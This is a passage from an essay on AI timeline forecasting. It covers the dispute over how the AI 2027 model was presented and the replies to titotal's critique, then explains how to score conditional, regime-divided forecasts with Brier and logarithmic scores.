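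That could matter for AI, where the ranges are very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2085. None of these experiments tested a range like that, or a forecast divided into regimes. They do support giving numbers instead of a general warning that the future is uncertain. Some loss of trust in the number may be appropriate. Van der Bles and colleagues consider it reasonable for people to rely less on a figure once they learn that it is uncertain.

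### The dispute over publishing fragile models

Readers can also trust a forecast too much. titotal's main complaint about how the AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* was that a casual reader would take the results for rigorous extrapolation, even though the model's basic structure had little support. The story came with graphs, computer code and five research appendices, and almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

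To show how much freedom a forecaster has, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible reason to ignore some of the points. Five of the curves put a superhuman coder between less than a year and about ten years away, and on the sixth it never arrived. titotal did not object to modeling one narrow possibility if the model's makers were clear about that, but did object to people basing life decisions on it. titotal advised choosing plans that could survive extreme uncertainty about AI.

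In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people can't put off their decisions until a better model exists, and that they will decide better if forecasters share their probabilities and reasons. He regarded titotal's public criticism as peer review that worked. He agreed that the model treated its parameters as too certain, but pointed out that this could hide faster outcomes as well as slower ones.

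Lifland made a similar argument in the project's own reply. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school has to act on some view of when AGI will arrive. Ignoring the subject in effect assumes that AGI is far away, and avoiding all long commitments assumes it could be close. Others can at least criticize an explicit guess, such as a 10% chance that AGI arrives before the person graduates. Lifland also found "extreme uncertainty" too vague to guide a plan. It could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, which gives a 0.3% chance during a three-year degree, or it could mean taking the leaders of AI companies somewhat seriously, which gives a far higher chance.

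These replies justify publishing a fragile model, but they don't answer the complaint about its presentation. Outsiders could correct the model only because it had been published. The project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for finding faults, and the corrections moved the model's median by more than two years. But many people who visited the website before the critique appeared may never have learned of the corrections. A note beside the main graph would have given casual readers the most important caveat without requiring them to read an appendix. It could have explained how much the date depended on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

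### How to score a conditional forecast

A forecaster who divides a forecast into regimes seems to have an excuse for any outcome. If an Automated Coder arrives by 2029, she can point to her 70%, and if it doesn't, to her 10%. Publishing the overall 34% removes part of that excuse, because others can score it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Her 34% would score 0.44 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't.

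Readers can test her forecast more strictly if she has defined the regimes in advance by something measurable, such as whether uplift in a particular survey doubles at least every 8.5 months until the end of 2028. Her report then gives a probability for each combination of growth and outcome. The table compares her forecast with that of someone who gives the regimes the same weights but gives the event a 34% chance in both.

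| What happens | Forecaster with 70% and 10% | Forecaster with 34% in both regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, event happens | 28% | 14% |
| Fast growth, no event | 12% | 26% |
| Slow growth, event happens | 6% | 20% |
| Slow growth, no event | 54% | 40% |

A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. It separates into two parts:

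log P(regime and outcome) = log P(regime) + log P(outcome | regime)

The first part measures how well she predicted growth, and the second how well she predicted its consequences. Although both forecasters published 34%, she does much worse than the other if growth is slow and the event happens anyway, because dividing the forecast gave her an additional way to be wrong.

A single result proves little, because events with a 6% chance sometimes happen. Testing a conditional forecast also takes more questions than testing an ordinary one. If growth is fast in 40 of 100 similar cases, only those 40 test a forecast of 70% given fast growth.

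Predictions about the next year or two provide evidence sooner. The AI Futures Project regularly compares the pace of real events with that in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. By August it had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, and was wondering whether it should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, the prediction with the largest error. Few forecasters check themselves this openly, but a forecaster who fixes the measures and the method beforehand has less room to grade leniently.

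A more serious loophole is that a forecaster can withdraw a forecast when its condition fails. If a forecast assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible, even a brief pause at one company could give the forecaster a reason to withdraw it. The worked report therefore specifies how long a slowdown has to last, the probability that nobody causes one, and the forecast if somebody does. If a slowdown happens, the forecaster's 80% for the condition gets a Brier score of 0.64, and others can still score her 5% forecast for the event. A forecaster who had given the condition 99% would get 0.98. One who had given it only 10% would score well, but would also have warned readers that the main forecast was unlikely to apply.

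Some deciding variables may never be measurable. Long after AI has taken over software research, researchers might still disagree about whether the returns to that research were above 1. A forecaster can put a weight on such a variable, but to make that weight testable, she has to connect it to something observable, such as whether each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. If she can't, only her overall forecast can be tested.
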